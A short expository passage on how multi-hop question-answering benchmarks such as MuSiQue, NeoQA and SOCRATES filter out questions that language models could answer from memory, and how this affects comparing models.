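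For MuSiQue, the age of the filtering models may now matter more than their architecture. A Longformer model in 2021 may well have failed to name the first President of Namibia without any text, but a current language model probably can. A question no longer meets the second half of the MuSiQue condition for a model that can answer one of its steps from memory. NeoQA, which Zhang and colleagues used alongside MuSiQue, avoids this problem because its events are invented.

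SOCRATES depends less on any one model. Its main filter searches documents for pairs of names, and its guessing test runs again for every new model. Each model's score therefore covers a different set of questions, so Yang and colleagues compare models only on questions valid for all of them.
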